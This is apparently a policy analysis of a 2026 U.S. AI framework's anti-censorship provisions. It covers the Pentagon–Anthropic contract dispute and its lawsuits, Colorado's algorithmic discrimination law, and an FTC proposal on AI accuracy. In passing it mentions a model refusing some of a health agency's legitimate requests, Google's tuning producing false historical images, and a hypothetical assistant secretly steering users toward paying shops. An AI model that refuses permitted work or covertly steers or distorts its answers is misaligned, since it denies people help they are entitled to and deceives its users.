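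A contract that only forbids bias lets each side choose its evidence. A vendor could cite a score above 90% for even-handedness, while an official who disliked the product could cite the model's low ratings of Trump. Even a contract with a set test and passing score would have to specify which fault it prohibits and count non-answers, or a vendor could pass by making its model avoid politics. That avoidance might be acceptable in a tool that drafts letters about pensions.

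The agency would need to test the product it actually receives, with its standing instructions in place, and repeat the test. Vasilyev detected three changes in the services behind the chatbots in a single month, and users could see little or no sign of them on screen.

Someone would still have to list the questions that have a settled answer. An agency can reasonably make that list for its own chatbot. A law covering privately sold chatbots, such as one requiring the audits Senator Blackburn has proposed, would need someone to make the list for everyone else.

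## The Anthropic dispute as a test of the principle

No agency has publicly dropped an AI vendor for political bias, but in February 2026 Trump ordered every agency to drop Anthropic over a different contract term. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two limits. Trump called the company "woke", and the department declared it a threat to national security. The White House published the framework three weeks later, and several commentators remarked on the irony.

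### The contract

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these two limits.

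In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions before a new deployment. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But it wanted the principle settled, and on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

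The two sides negotiated politely by email while arguing in public. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would name it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the limits. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats seem contradictory, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

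### The penalties

Trump acted before the deadline, posting at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. The post, which cited no statute, also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out.

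About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

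Afterwards, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal finding the next day, relying on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10, first enacted in 2010, lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, defines the risk more broadly. Neither covers the ban on all business with Anthropic, and the department later conceded that no statute did.

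On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The California case

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March. In San Francisco, it sued the department and more than a dozen other agencies over Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 finding. It also petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because only that court can hear challenges under the 2018 law.

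Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, six days after the White House published the framework. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about security, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The government appealed on 2 April, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, paused the appeal until the ruling in Washington.

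On 27 August Lin gave Anthropic a final judgment on most of its claims. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that the case involved only a failed negotiation, not speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had publicly debated how the government should use AI, and such debate is still protected when it overlaps with a contract.

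Lin drew her evidence of motive mostly from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew when the company began behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin found that it had not proved this. The two limits had been in place for two years, and nobody in the department had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

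Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that the company did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert sabotage. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the government dropped Michael's claim.

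At the summer hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not give a yes-or-no answer.

Lin did not decide Anthropic's separate claim that the government had discriminated based on content and viewpoint. Her judgment therefore protects what Amodei said about Claude, but leaves open whether the Constitution protects what Claude writes or a company's choices about what its model will do.

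### The appeals court in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the finding under the 2018 law. The judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was then fighting Iran.

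On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the opinion. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to perform. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this requires no bad motive, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They considered Anthropic's lack of a kill switch irrelevant because the company trains every new version of Claude and the department could not keep using old ones forever.

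On free speech, Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected but found that it had not caused the exclusion. He attributed the exclusion to the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the statute, "manipulate" appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, not an open refusal to sell on certain terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

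The rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the facts. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower Section 3252. He was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law, not Trump's order or the ban on all business with Anthropic. But Lin thought Anthropic's speech had substantially motivated the government, while Katsas thought the refused contract term explained the exclusion.

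There is evidence for both Katsas's and Lin's views. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and made it conditional on the contract term, which supports Katsas. But Michael's memo, which was the whole written rationale for the designation, lists Anthropic's press statements as a reason. That would be odd if they played no part, so the memo supports Lin. The refusal probably started the dispute, and the publicity probably made the punishment worse. If so, Katsas is more convincing about the exclusion from defence systems, and Lin about everything that went beyond it.

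On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The government's appeal in California was also open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Under the rulings so far, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but agencies can't enforce Trump's order or Hegseth's wider ban. Congress may change the law before the courts finish. A defence bill pending at the end of July included a provision barring the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

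### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon has a good argument that does not depend on Anthropic's politics. A commander needs to know before an operation that a tool will be available, and a supplier that reserves a say over lawful missions makes that less certain. Michael testified that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection, but an officer might reasonably not want to depend on such assurances.

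Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. A columnist in the Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* (2026) compared Anthropic to Boeing selling the F-18 with "a list of things you can't bomb with it".

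The comparison fits the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely a warning that its product wasn't good enough, and we would expect a plane maker to speak up if it knew its jet could not fly safely in some conditions. The surveillance limit was closer to a policy judgment, which Americans elect a president and a Congress, not Amodei, to make. Hegseth made this point in his post, and it is a strong reason for the military to choose another supplier.

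The government is also right that a usage limit is not obviously speech. It restricts what a customer may do with a product, much as a lease might bar a tenant from running a factory in the flat. Anthropic could reply that its choice of limits expresses the company's values, but most contract terms express somebody's values, and if a court accepted this reply, nearly every business dispute would involve the First Amendment. Lin avoided the problem by relying on Amodei's public statements about the limits.

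None of this explains why the Pentagon needed to do more than stop buying from Anthropic. The same columnist, who thought Anthropic's fears were ridiculous, wrote that the company could refuse the sale and the Pentagon could find another vendor and "quietly move on".

### Declining to buy and punishing

The government can decline to buy a company's product without punishing the company, but it is punishing the company if it also uses its power to damage the company's business with others. Lin relied on a version of this distinction. Under *Umbehr*, the 1996 case on retaliation against contractors, courts give the government some latitude by weighing its interests as a customer against the contractor's right to speak. Lin held that this latitude did not apply because officials had used sovereign power, which a private customer does not have. Her preliminary injunction expressly left the department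 free to replace Claude by lawful means.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity was plainly a punishment, since the military gains nothing when a boot supplier stops using Claude for email. Trump's order is harder to classify because it covered only the government's own use. But it was permanent and applied to agencies that have nothing to do with war, such as the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Trump also attached a threat of prosecution, which a customer who merely found the product unsuitable would have had no reason to make.

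The formal finding falls between the two. A buyer can reasonably tell its contractors not to use a certain component in what they sell it, and the department needed some way to keep Claude out of the products it bought from other companies. But an official security-risk label also frightens customers with no connection to the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, pointed out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

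### The June export controls

On 12 June the administration placed two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic complied by shutting them down for everyone, according to EFF. The research firm Gartner said that no government had previously cut off an AI model that customers were already using.

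Officials said they feared that people could use the models to find and exploit weaknesses in software. That was a serious reason, and Anthropic had supported it earlier by describing Mythos as too dangerous for public release. EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, objected that other companies' models had similar abilities but faced no such controls. The government only encouraged those companies to submit new models for testing 30 days before release. EFF did not claim to know whether the controls were another punishment or a misguided security measure. The unequal treatment is suspicious given what had happened in February, but no official is on record linking the controls to Anthropic's views.

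By 18 June Anthropic and the administration were discussing whether to lift the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*. The Fable line returned to the market, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

### How the coercion clause would apply

Applied to the five main acts, the coercion clause's tests of coercion, content and motive give roughly these results:

| Act | Coercion | Aimed at content | Partisan or ideological motive |
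|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's ultimatum, 24 February | Yes | No, at permitted uses | Weak evidence |
| Trump's order to agencies, 27 February | Yes, given the threat of prosecution | No | Strong evidence |
| Hegseth's ban on all business, 27 February | Yes | No | Strong evidence |
| Supply chain risk finding, 3 March | Probably | No | Disputed |
| Export controls, 12 June | Yes | No, at who could use the models | Weak evidence |

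The evidence of motive is strongest for the two posts. The clause concerns the officials' own agenda, and Trump and Hegseth were attacking Anthropic's ideology, but an official who punishes a company for being left-wing is acting for a partisan reason in any ordinary sense. Alan Raul, who worked in the Reagan White House and signed a brief supporting Anthropic, writes in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026) that Trump has used similar insults against law firms, universities, broadcasters and judges. The evidence is weaker for the ultimatum, because Hegseth had demanded the same term from every AI vendor and could cite a military reason for it.

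Anthropic would have difficulty showing coercion to alter "content", because the two limits existed only in the contract and deleting them would not have changed Claude's answers. The clause would fit better if officials had attacked a limit that Anthropic had trained into the model. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem without a dispute. If an official had instead threatened the company until it trained Claude to stop refusing those requests, that would have been coercion to alter content, though a health agency would be unlikely to have an ideological reason.

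The clause also does not mention retaliation. If a company loses business because its chief executive criticised the government, it has suffered for its own speech, but the government has not forced it to change what its product writes. The redress clause does not cover retaliation either. Anthropic won in California under the existing First Amendment rule against retaliation, and a statute that copied the framework's wording would have added little to its case.

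Congress could close the gap by also prohibiting retaliation. It would then have to protect the government's freedom to choose its own tools, perhaps with an exception for official use like the one in the later JAWBONE Act. It would also have to prevent officials from extending that exception to a contractor's unrelated business.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law makes the limits of such an exception more important. Nearly every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. If motive is irrelevant and "manipulate" includes openly shaping what a model will do, an official who dislikes a model's refusals could call them a supply chain risk. The official would still have to show a danger to national security, but courts tend to defer to the government on that question.

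## State anti-discrimination laws and the charge that they make AI lie

Trump wrote in Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order that led to the framework, that state laws are "increasingly responsible for requiring entities to embed ideological bias within models". His one example was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to produce "false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. His earlier order on woke AI had concerned biases that developers chose themselves.

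The order did not overturn any state law, according to the law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14365*. Trump instead told federal agencies to sue states, list their most burdensome AI laws, withhold money and reinterpret consumer-protection law.

### What Colorado required

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, which the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes as AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people's education, jobs, finances, health care, housing or insurance. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as using such a system in a way that caused "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on a trait such as race, sex, age or disability. Differential treatment means judging people by the trait itself. Differential impact, usually called disparate impact, means applying the same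 rule to everyone when it harms one group more, whether or not the harm is intended.

Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. The businesses also had to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems every year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A developer that discovered a discrimination risk had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and its customers, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

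None of these duties told a developer what a chatbot must say about race or sex. The act did not treat a chatbot that only answered questions as high-risk, as long as its use policy prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. That state-imposed condition on content supports a free-speech complaint better than the rules on hiring and lending do.

### The lawsuit and the repeal

Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The company alleged viewpoint discrimination. It also argued that the Colorado AI Act burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied people equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

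The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April. The federal government had never before directly joined a case against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The move is the most visible result of Trump's order to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, although the department did not answer when Axios asked whether the case and the order were connected.

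In court, the Justice Department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". Its lawyers also accused Colorado of putting preferred demographic outcomes above "accurate and merit-based outputs", Fox News reported. David Sacks stated the charge more simply in a post quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026): "AI models should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI".

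Weiser joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. On 27 April a magistrate judge blocked penalties until two weeks after a ruling on the injunction that xAI planned to request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's legislature replaced the act before any such ruling. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May, and it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The 2024 act never took effect, so nobody can point to an AI output that it distorted.

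The administration can claim some credit for the repeal, but probably not much. Legislators had tried and failed to amend the act in a regular and a special session in 2025, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the cuts. The replacement also had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

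SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences an important decision about someone. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business must give notice that it uses such technology. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the technology's role and let the person correct inaccurate personal data. Nobody has a right to have a prediction or score changed, so it is hard to describe the law as a demand for false outputs.

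Companies can still be liable for discrimination, and a developer and its customer can't shift that responsibility by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Weiser's office was still drafting rules in October and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw objected that such a promise isn't binding.

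### The missing list and the money that depended on it

Trump gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of onerous state AI laws. The list had to include at least those that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and those that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. Commerce had still not published it by May, according to the Japanese edition of Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

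The delay mattered because Trump had tied other measures to the list. States on it were to lose access to leftover money from a federal broadband programme, except funds for building networks. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, but its 90-day deadline would start only when Commerce published the list. Trump also told agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or agreed not to enforce it, which they could do without the list. No state is known to have lost money over an AI law.

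Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report.

### The trade commission's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main federal law against deceiving consumers. Trump had told its chairman to explain when that law overrides state laws requiring changes to a model's truthful outputs. On 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement and asked for comments by 31 July. The commission is not known to have adopted a final version.

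AI companies market their products as tools that give the best answer they can, and the FTC quotes their marketing as evidence, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). The FTC reasons that consumers therefore expect a model to pursue the goal they gave it, so a company that secretly steers the model towards another goal, such as an ideological one, may be deceiving them. In the FTC's view, this is true even if the company did it to obey a state law, and the state law is then "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with federal law.

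The first part of this is ordinary consumer law. A shopping assistant that secretly favours whichever shop pays its maker deceives its users, and secretly favouring a political party isn't obviously different. The case for overriding state law is much weaker. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concedes that a company may avoid deception by telling users clearly that its model puts other objectives first. If so, a company can usually obey both laws by adjusting its model as the state requires and disclosing that it has done so.

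Even the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally sceptical of regulation, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act too. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* likewise found no meaningful argument for preemption in the proposal. The FTC's example was also out of date. Colorado had repealed its 2024 act seven weeks earlier, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

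The proposal also bears on the framework's censorship section, because the FTC is a federal agency that can investigate and sue companies. EFF (2026), in a joint comment with the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argued that the policy would have the commission decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that its vagueness invites jawboning. If the FTC threatened a company until it retrained its chatbot, a dispute under the coercion clause would again depend on motive. The FTC would say it was policing deception, but the company could cite the fact that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had asked the public about the "subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

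### A hiring example

The order rests on the argument that state anti-discrimination laws force developers to falsify a model's output, because those laws penalise unequal results even when the output reflects a true pattern.

Suppose a company uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of staying in a job for a year, and interviews everyone who scores at least 70%. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and 600 men and 400 women reach the cutoff. Federal regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate deserves scrutiny if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Suppose also that the scores are accurate for both men and women, so that about 65% of the applicants of either sex who score 65% would stay.

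The company would need to interview 80 more women to reach four-fifths. If the developer put them over the cutoff by changing their scores from 65% to 70%, the model would give false results, as Trump feared.

The company could instead lower the cutoff to 65% for everyone. Suppose 700 men and 560 women now qualify, so the number of women is exactly four-fifths the number of men. The company has paid for 260 more interviews and accepted applicants who are somewhat more likely to leave, which may be a bad bargain, but it hasn't changed any scores or lied to anyone.

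The scores could also be wrong to begin with. Suppose the model treats a gap in employment as a sign of unreliability, and gives a hundred women who took time off to raise children a 65% chance of staying, when 75% of such women would stay. Correcting that mistake makes the model more truthful and also reduces the disparity, because 500 women then qualify under the original cutoff, which brings their rate to 83% of the men's.

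The argument is stronger if the scores are right and the company really needs the 70% cutoff, because then no honest change to the model will close the gap. But federal employment law allows some gaps. An employer can defend a requirement as a business necessity, and generally loses only if it refused an equally effective alternative with less disparity. Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" impact, a word that Trump left out when he quoted it. Since 1991, federal law has also prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. A developer that altered women's scores to comply with Colorado's law could have caused its customers to break the federal one.

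A factual answer is different from a decision about a person. If the true shares of men and women who stay in such jobs are 70% and 62%, a chatbot can say so, and the Colorado act didn't penalise that answer. An employer that rejected a woman because of the 62% figure would be breaking long-standing federal law, even though the figure is correct. The Supreme Court decided a similar question in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), where an employer had charged women more for their pensions because women on average live longer. The Court accepted that they do, but held that the employer could not charge an individual woman more because of that average.

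The charge has more merit when applied to developers of general models. A company such as xAI doesn't set a customer's cutoff or see the customer's applicants, so its main option is to change the model. To meet a vague duty of reasonable care, it might train the model to avoid any answer that reflects badly on one group, even if the answer is true. Google's tuning for diversity produced false historical pictures, though no state required the tuning. Colorado's act could have encouraged similar overcorrection, although it did not require it.

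### The states' and civil-rights groups' reply

Opponents of the FTC's proposal mostly disputed its premise that a model's output is truthful until a state interferes. The State Attorneys General (2026) agreed that consumers value accuracy, but wrote that models are "not inherently unbiased" and that removing unlawful bias is "a Feature, not a Bug". The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* (2026) similarly warned that systems will learn and repeat inaccurate content unless developers keep working to remove bias. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), joined by eight other groups, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

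They are right about cases like the misread employment gap. A model trained on a company's past decisions learns whom its managers favoured as well as who did good work, so it can predict the managers' choices accurately without measuring merit accurately. But some differences between groups are real, and a developer that hides them makes the model less accurate, however good its reasons. Someone has to examine each model to find out which kind of disparity it has. The impact assessments that Colorado dropped would have required some of that work.

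Another reply, from EPIC (2026), was that obeying a state law against AI harms is not deception, and that the FTC has no authority to override such laws. This objection explains why the White House also turned to Congress, whose power to override state law is much clearer.

### What the framework would leave to the states

The censorship section restrains only federal officials, so even a state law that did make models lie would not violate it. The White House addresses state laws in the framework's final section, on preemption, where it asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to keep states from regulating AI development. It also wants to stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be legal without it, and from penalising developers for other people's illegal use of their models.

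The White House would leave in place state laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud or for the protection of children and consumers, along with zoning rules for AI infrastructure and a state's rules for its own use of AI. The America First Policy Institute wants a federal law to distinguish by subject, separating child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

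Under the White House's framework, Congress would clearly have overridden Colorado's 2024 duties on developers. It would probably not have overridden ordinary state civil-rights laws, since they apply to an employer whether it uses a model, a written test or a manager's hunch. Many of those laws recognise disparate impact, so the employer in the example could face much the same pressure to reduce the gap even if Congress overrode every state law with "AI" in its title. Congress would have to change civil-rights law to remove that pressure, and the framework contains no such proposal.

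States also regulate AI content for reasons unrelated to discrimination. Colorado's new chatbot law, which also takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and to have procedures for conversations about suicide, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Minnesota bans using AI to create fake nude images of real people. xAI challenged that law too, and on 4 September a federal court refused for the second time to block it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Both laws are specific to AI, so whether they survived would depend on how broadly Congress wrote the exceptions.

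Preemption overrides laws, so it would do even less about informal pressure, such as a governor phoning an AI company to complain about an answer. If the governor threatened the company, it could already sue under the First Amendment, and it could seek damages because Section 1983 covers state officials.

A state attorney general would have more leverage over an AI company by opening an investigation under the state's general consumer-protection law than by making a phone call. The framework would leave those laws in place, and courts in many states look to the FTC's interpretations when they apply them. If the FTC adopts its theory that undisclosed ideological steering is deceptive, a Republican attorney general could use it against a chatbot that ranks Trump last, and a Democratic one could use it against Grok.

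## How the right and the left read the provision

Most people who responded to the framework in March 2026 argued about preemption, and many never mentioned the censorship section. Those who did mention it mostly approved of its wording, though several complained that the administration was already doing what it had asked Congress to forbid. The widest disagreement was among conservatives, some of whom wanted to stop the government from pressuring AI companies, while others wanted the government to stop those companies from slighting conservatives.

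### Free-market support for a limit on government

Dean Ball, who helped draft the 2025 Action Plan as a White House adviser, wrote in a post reproduced by Reason that he was "especially heartened by this section". He agreed that Congress should prevent government coercion over "the free speech rights of AI developers and users alike". Ball assumes here that developers have speech rights in what their models write, which courts have not settled.

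Reason also welcomed the redress clause, but found it surprising from an administration with a "demonstrated hostility to the First Amendment", and "rather ironic" so soon after the Anthropic affair. The magazine wrongly said that the administration had tried to "compel certain outputs" from Anthropic. The dispute was over limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, not over Claude's answers. The clause is still ironic, though, because Trump had attacked the company for its politics.

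The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, made the same complaint at more length in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), published on 26 March, the day a judge first ruled for Anthropic. The paper supported the censorship section, but called the Anthropic dispute the most egregious government jawboning in recent memory and concluded that the administration "should heed its own advice". It also called the framework as a whole an "immensely reasonable baseline" for Congress, which makes its criticism hard to dismiss as partisan.

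NetChoice, the technology industry trade group that fought Florida's and Texas's social media laws in *Moody*, praised the section's "strong language" in *White House Releases AI Framework to Govern Tech for Americans Nationwide*. But it warned that the framework's proposals for checking users' ages could themselves censor protected speech if Congress required people to show identification. NetChoice's members would have to run those checks, which would also affect adults who don't want to identify themselves to a chatbot.

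Other free-market writers praised the framework without commenting on this section. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said it reflected a "try-first" approach to AI, unlike the "regulate-first" approach of Senator Blackburn's bill. Neil Chilson, who had defended the July 2025 order as a light touch, called the new document a "serious framework" for removing barriers. In the remarks that Reason quoted, both were discussing AI policy in general. Longe (2026), in *The White House Got AI Right. Congress Could Still Get It Wrong*, praised the whole document as Washington's first serious attempt to govern AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned consumers and children's safety in his statement of support, but not censorship.

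The conservative site PJ Media reported that "free speech advocates" strongly supported the section, but its only example was Ball. RedState (2026) quoted the coercion clause and said it "lands differently" when the government itself uses these systems, since the Senate had approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for its staff. This is close to the procurement problem, but RedState didn't mention the order on woke AI.

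### From "censorship" to "conservatives"

Populist conservatives tended to read the section as a promise about Big Tech. MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of a conservative media watchdog, quoted the opening sentence about AI that silences lawful political expression but left out both recommendations, which restrict only the federal government. Below the article, the group urged readers to demand that Big Tech "mirror the First Amendment" and give conservatives "equal footing".

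Taken literally, that would require private companies to carry nearly all lawful speech, which would conflict with *Moody*. An official who threatened a company to get the same result could also violate the coercion clause if a court considered the demand ideological.

The policy's slogan changed in a similar way. The Foundation for American Innovation lists the "four Cs" promoted by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, as child safety, communities, creators and censorship. *Four 'C'heers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, by Daniel Cochrane and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, credits the White House with a commitment to children, creators, communities and "conservatives". Blackburn uses the same list, but the word "conservatives" does not appear in the framework. The substitution changes the policy, because a rule against government censorship protects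 a progressive chatbot company as much as a conservative one, while a promise to protect conservatives could justify government action against the progressive company.

Blackburn released her draft on 18 March. Its full title begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate*, and the initials of the whole title roughly spell TRUMP AMERICA AI. She declined to endorse the White House's proposal, according to *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block. A month later, she wrote in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Blackburn, 2026) that her bill would accomplish the framework's six key objectives.

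None of the 17 titles in Blackburn's draft stops federal officials from pressuring AI companies or helps Americans seek redress for such pressure. The closest provision, in the title on children, prevents government bodies from enforcing a duty of care on platforms because of users' viewpoints. To address censorship, the draft would instead repeal Section 230, require yearly audits for political bias, and create a statute based on Trump's order about woke AI.

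### The end of Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1996, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Facebook. The section also lets services remove posts in good faith without becoming liable.

Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of a user's post because the service moderated its message boards. The ruling gave services a legal incentive not to moderate, which Section 230 removed.

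The Senate draft would repeal all of Section 230 two years after becoming law. The Institute for Family Studies argues that technology companies have used its protection to avoid lawsuits for harming children and "censoring speech", and that the delay would force the industry "to the table" to negotiate a replacement. It cites Senator Rand Paul, a longtime defender of Section 230 who turned against it after what he described as censorship by Google and Meta.

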